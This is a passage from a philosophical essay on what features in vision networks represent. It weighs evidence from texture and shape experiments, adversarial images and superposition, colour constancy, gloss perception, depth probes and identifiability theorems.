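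However, the experiment removed shape more thoroughly than texture. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds sharp lines where tiles meet, and these lines may themselves confuse a network. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with great confidence, so they probably contain several cues that are each sufficient for classification, and losing one would do less harm than usual. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that these networks need texture above all, but it doesn't establish exactly how much more they need local shape than texture.

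The smoothing filter should also weaken the responses of high-low frequency detectors, because it removes much of the fine pattern on the sharp side of an outline. If these ResNets have such detectors, the modest loss of accuracy suggests that later layers can mostly rely on other cues, so smoothing would change the networks' outputs less than the detectors' responses.

Local shape is still an image pattern, so Burgert and colleagues' conclusion replaces one image pattern with another. The stability of CLIP's answers is more relevant to whether features track things in the scene. CLIP gave nearly the same answers with or without fine texture, colour or the overall layout, so none of these can be the only thing its outputs track. But every edited photograph still depicted the same object, so the results are compatible with CLIP's outputs tracking *pictured* objects.

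### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gives it a different category. It seems to show a network responding to almost nothing. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the alterations often contain patterns that really do predict the category in ordinary photographs, although people can't make sense of them. (Their "features" are properties of the data, not parts of a network.)

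In their main experiment, they altered photographs until a network put them in a new category, then labelled each one with that category. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". A second network trained only on these images nevertheless did well on new, unaltered photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) explains that the training set had two versions. The invisible patterns predicted the new labels in both, so a network could learn those patterns from either. The visible contents predicted the labels in only one version, and did so misleadingly, as if every dog had become a "cat".

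*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a further experiment that removed such patterns from the training photographs. Networks trained on the cleaned photographs were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. The paper also describes a study in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance for most of them. People can therefore perceive some of these patterns, at least partly.

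These experiments show that networks use the patterns, because altering them changes the output. They also show that the output is unstable, since it changes even though the pictured dog does not. Suppose a feature for cats activates on the altered photograph. This response is an error if the feature represents cats, but correct if it represents an image pattern that goes with cats.

A more recent explanation involves superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Activity along one direction then also registers slightly along others. For example, suppose that 400 directions each overlap with the direction for "cat" by either 0.05 or −0.05. An attacker who shifts the activity along each by 0.1, up where the overlap is positive and down where it is negative, raises the reading for "cat" by 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2. If the 400 directions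 were perpendicular to the "cat" direction, the reading would not change.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) first linked adversarial vulnerability to superposition, the packing of many features into few units. In its small artificial networks, vulnerability rose and fell with the number of features per dimension, but Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much this explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the primary one. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed how easy the network was to fool, and that training a network to resist attacks changed its superposition. They report that such training also changed superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage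 Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also connects superposition to adversarial vulnerability, using toy models and public datasets.

The ResNet18 result suggests that superposition causes vulnerability but doesn't establish it, because training against attacks might reduce each separately. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment also counts against interference as the whole explanation. If an alteration exploited only the overlaps between directions inside one network, a second network should not have learned about real cats from it, unless its directions overlapped in similar ways. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might also predict this kind of transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* allows for both possibilities by distinguishing attacks that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

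The two explanations have different consequences for content. When interference activates a "cat" direction, the image contains no cat and may contain no pattern associated with cats. If it contains neither, the activation is an error whether the direction represents cats or a cat-like image pattern. It would be correct only if the direction represented activity in the previous layer. Widening the image pattern to include whatever pixels cause the interference would bring back the disjunction problem.

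### Colour under changing light

Constancy experiments test stability more directly by changing the lighting while a surface stays the same. In *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) rendered images of an object floating in a simple room. The object had one of 1,600 surface colours and was lit by one of 279 natural lights. Six coloured patches on the back wall had the same surfaces in every image. A small convolutional network had to name the object's surface colour. It could not do this reliably from the object's pixels alone, because a change of light often shifted them further than the difference between neighbouring surface colours.

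The researchers then tested the network under four new lights. It typically chose the right surface in 80% of images, while a control network trained under only one light almost never chose the right one.

To measure how far a network corrects for lighting, they used the colour constancy index:

CCI = 1 − (error / shift)

The shift is how far the light moved the surface's apparent colour from its appearance in standard daylight. The error is the colour difference, under the same light, between the surface the network chose and the right one. If the shift is 10 units and the error is 2, the index is 0.8. A network that did not adjust for the light would have an error equal to the shift, and so an index of 0. The table gives the results when Flachot and colleagues changed the room without retraining the network.

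| Change to the room | Median index |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Removed the six patches | 0.62 |
| Gave the patches their colours in standard daylight | 0.22 |
| Gave the whole background its colours in standard daylight | Below 0 |

In the last condition, the object was lit by the test light, but its surroundings looked as they would in daylight. The network did as badly as the control network. Flachot and colleagues conclude that the network corrects for lighting entirely by comparing the object with its surroundings.

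Someone who favours image patterns can say that the network represents this comparison between regions of the image, and that its answer to the false background is therefore correct. Balthazar describes stand-ins of this kind in vision generally. But the failure doesn't refute the view that the network represents things in the scene. Flachot and colleagues expect people to fail in the same condition, and we don't usually conclude from this that people never see the colours of surfaces.

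The source of the training labels favours the distal reading. The labels came from the program that drew the scenes, not from people looking at pictures, so two combinations of surface and light that produced the same pixels would still have had different labels. Success therefore depended on the surface in the simulated scene. Consumer-based and teleosemantic theories require this dependence for distal content, and the ImageNet labels don't provide it.

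Second, the researchers trained ten copies of the network from different random starting points, and the copies came to rely on different cues. Without the wall patches, one copy lost about 20% of its accuracy and another lost 60%. With only the red patch hidden, one lost 22% and another 2.3%. No single comparison between image regions describes what all ten copies do, but "surface colour" does. A critic who says that each copy represents its own combination of cues would need ten different contents to explain the copies' similar success.

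This evidence concerns the outputs, whose meaning could be guessed from the training labels. The intermediate layers differed more between networks. The small network arranged surface colours along dimensions like those of human colour vision. ResNets trained on the same task also performed well, but their arrangement was more complex.

### Gloss and human-like errors

A network trained without labels for the scene is a harder case for distal content. In *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) trained ten networks on 10,000 computer-generated images of bumpy surfaces. The surfaces were either matte or glossy, and the lighting, colour and bump height also varied. Without any labels for gloss, each network learned to compress an image into a code of ten numbers and use that code to predict pixels.

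A linear decoder could nonetheless tell matte from glossy using the ten numbers with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 99.4% for networks trained on the correct labels. It could also recover information about the lighting and the bumps. The ten numbers together predicted these properties much better than any single number did, so gloss corresponded to a direction in the code rather than to one unit.

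To find out whether the networks use that direction, Storrs and colleagues moved a code along it and had the network generate new images from the result. Twenty people then sorted the images from least to most glossy, and their order closely followed the changes to the code. Gloss, or at least the look of gloss, could therefore be decoded from the codes, and the network used it to generate images.

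The unsupervised networks' gloss predictions changed with the bumpiness of a surface, much as people's judgements do. People tend to see bumpier surfaces as glossier, even when the material is the same. Storrs and colleagues used 20 sequences in which only the height of the bumps changed. They chose sequences for which the unsupervised networks and networks trained on gloss labels made different predictions. The unsupervised networks predicted 71% of the variation in people's judgements in a typical sequence. They also correctly predicted whether apparent gloss rose steadily or peaked in the middle for 18 of the 20. The label-trained networks' predictions mostly ran in the opposite direction to people's judgements.

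On 50 other surfaces, the unsupervised networks accounted for 84% of the variation in people's gloss ratings, compared with 73% for the true reflectance. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) has since used the images and ratings as a benchmark for other networks.

Storrs and colleagues describe the result as a partial separation of distal causes. If the direction represents reflectance, its response to bumpier surfaces is a misrepresentation, much like a person's. But they also found that the code contained information about the coverage, contrast and sharpness of highlights, and that weakening any of these in an image lowered the predicted gloss. Bumps change the highlights, so if the direction represents some combination of these highlight properties, its response to bumpier surfaces may have been accurate.

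The networks make errors like those we call misperceptions of gloss in people, but on a consumer-based view this resemblance does not show that the networks represent reflectance. People use gloss to judge whether a floor is wet or a plate is clean, and can be wrong about those things. The networks used their codes only to predict pixels, so their errors need not be errors about a surface.

*Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks* (Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2026) makes the resemblance still less decisive. In the study, 295 people judged the gloss of 3,888 images, which combined 36 shapes with 36 kinds of lighting and three viewpoints. People agreed with each other more than with the true reflectance. One person's judgements typically correlated with the average of the others' at 0.86, while the correlation with true reflectance was only 0.52.

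The researchers then trained networks of different sizes, some to predict people's judgements and others to predict true reflectance. The smallest one applied a single filter, **k**, to every 15-by-15-pixel patch of the image and kept only the largest result:

gloss = max over positions *p* of (**k** · **x**ₚ) + *b*

Here **x**ₚ is the patch at position *p* and *b* is a constant. The resulting filter responds to a bright blob with diagonal ridges. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with people's judgements, higher than any network trained on true reflectance achieved. It also classified 185 photographs of real materials as matte or glossy with 91.9% accuracy.

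Predicting true reflectance took far more computation. ResNet18, trained on hundreds of thousands of extra images, reached a correlation of about 0.9 with reflectance, but its correlation with people's judgements stayed below 0.5.

So a system can share many human errors about gloss while clearly computing an image pattern. The comparison with Storrs and colleagues isn't exact, because their networks produced human-like errors without training on human judgements, which is more surprising. But a close match to people isn't enough to show that a feature tracks reflectance. ResNet18's accuracy across many shapes and lighting conditions is better evidence, because no simple highlight pattern would be as accurate.

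### Depth in pictures without scenes

Depth is a clear example of a distal property, because a flat image contains only clues to it. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023) used probes to decode depth from the activations of a latent diffusion model, a network that generates a picture by gradually removing noise from a compressed version of it. The researchers also found that editing the activations changed the picture, which is evidence that the network uses the depth information the probes decoded.

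It is less clear what the depth belongs to. When a network generates a picture of a street, there is no real street whose distances the activations could match. They can match only the depth that the picture appears to have. A defender of distal content could say that the activations represent an imaginary street, as a novelist's sentence can, but that reply relies on a theory of content for other cases.

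Later studies examined networks that take photographs as input. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024), El Banani, Raj and colleagues count a network as aware of three-dimensional structure only if its activations encode the structure of the scene and represent the same surface consistently from different viewpoints. They report several limitations in the networks of the time. In *ImageNet3D* (2024), linear decoders estimated which way an object was facing, and estimates within 30 degrees counted as correct. DINOv2 did much better than the other networks, followed by MAE, DINO and MiDaS, which was trained to estimate depth. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) extends such tests to networks trained on video, and argues that depth and consistency across views are not always the best measures for comparing different kinds of networks.

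These tests show what a decoder can recover, but not whether the network uses depth, because the researcher trains the decoder. They also don't distinguish real depth from pictured depth, because a decoder would output the same distances for a street and for a flat print that yields the same pixels.

Fel and colleagues examined which of DINOv2's directions a depth decoder uses and found three families, each responding to a different group of monocular cues (depth cues available to one eye, such as perspective, shading and blur). "Depth" is a doubtful label for a direction that responds to only one kind of cue, as the high-low frequency detector does. The decoder combines the families, as the boundary unit combines its three cues, so its output is a better candidate for a representation of depth, although the decoder isn't part of DINOv2.

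Classification depended on another group, which Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" detectors. They are active everywhere in an image except on the object. Suppose one is active on the sky, the grass and a fence around a rabbit, but not on the rabbit. The active patches share no texture or colour, only their position outside the rabbit. Network Dissection would give this detector a score of zero for "rabbit" because its active region never overlaps the rabbit, even though its inactive region shows exactly where the rabbit is.

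Such a direction can't represent a pattern within a single patch, but it could represent a pattern in the whole image, which attention heads make available at every patch. If later computation uses the direction to identify a rabbit, the evidence candidate also fits unusually well, because a patch of sky then serves as evidence for "rabbit" even though it doesn't look like a rabbit.

### Theorems about recovering hidden causes

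Several mathematical results suggest that good training leads features to the causes of images. Let **z** be a list of numbers for the hidden causes, such as the direction of the light and the gloss of a surface. Let *g* be the process that turns them into an image, and *f* the network's computation from the image to a layer of features. The claim is that

*f*(*g*(**z**)) = *M***z** + **c**

where *M* is a fixed, invertible table of weights and **c** is a fixed list of constants. In other words, the features are the causes themselves, apart from a simple remixing.

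For example, suppose one feature equals 0.6 × gloss + 0.8 × light, and another equals 0.8 × gloss − 0.6 × light. Neither feature stands for gloss alone, but 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second equals gloss, so gloss has its own direction.

*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) proves a result of this kind for contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs to related images and different outputs to unrelated ones. *Embed and Emulate* (2022) summarises it as recovery of the causes up to an affine transformation, which is the equation above. The basic version makes these assumptions:

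- The causes are points on a sphere, and all points are equally common.
- Two related images have similar causes, which differ according to a particular bell-shaped distribution (the von Mises–Fisher distribution).
- Different causes always produce different images.
- The network has as many features as the sphere has dimensions, is flexible enough, has unlimited data and reaches the best possible result in training.

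*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) extends the idea to ordinary classification with labels. The main step is short. Suppose each category *a* has typical causes **v**ₐ, a point on the sphere, and that the causes of its images cluster around that point with density proportional to exp(κ**v**ₐ · **z**), where κ measures how tight the cluster is. If the categories are equally common, then for any two categories *a* and *b*,

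log [P(*a* | **z**) / P(*b* | **z**)] = κ(**v**ₐ − **v**_b) · **z**

A classifier multiplies its last features by a list of weights **w**ₐ for each category and converts the results into probabilities. The logarithm of its ratio for the same two categories is (**w**ₐ − **w**_b) · *f*(*g*(**z**)). If training is perfect and different causes produce different images, the two expressions must be equal:

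(**w**ₐ − **w**_b) · *f*(*g*(**z**)) = κ(**v**ₐ − **v**_b) · **z**

Each pair of categories gives one such equation. With enough categories that differ sufficiently, the equations completely determine the features as a linear function of the causes. If the features and weights also have a fixed length, this function can only be a rotation or reflection.

This may encourage defenders of distal content, because it explains how a network trained only on images and labels could develop a direction for gloss. Storrs and colleagues found something similar in practice, though with a different training method. But real photographs satisfy the assumptions loosely at best. Many of the things that cause an ImageNet picture to look as it does don't affect its category, and few categories form tidy clusters on a sphere.

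However, even a network that met every assumption would not settle what its features represent. If different causes always produce different images, the process *g* has an inverse on the images it produces, and each image reveals its causes exactly. For any cause, such as gloss, define an image property *q* as the value of gloss that *g*⁻¹ assigns to the image **x**:

*q*(**x**) = gloss(*g*⁻¹(**x**))

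The image property *q* and the gloss of the surface then always have the same value. A direction that tracks one tracks the other equally well and carries the same mutual information about both. Stability can't separate them either, because any experiment that changes the gloss must also change *q*. Editing the direction would change the output in the same way whether we describe the direction as representing *q* or gloss.

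Schulte might still prefer gloss as the more natural of the two, but the theorem doesn't supply a reason to agree.

To tell whether features track image patterns or things in the scene, we need different causes that produce the same image, such as a glossy surface and a matte one with perfect highlights painted on it. The theorems assume that such pairs don't exist. Where they exist, the pixels are identical, so the features must have the same values for both surfaces and can't be an invertible remixing of the causes.
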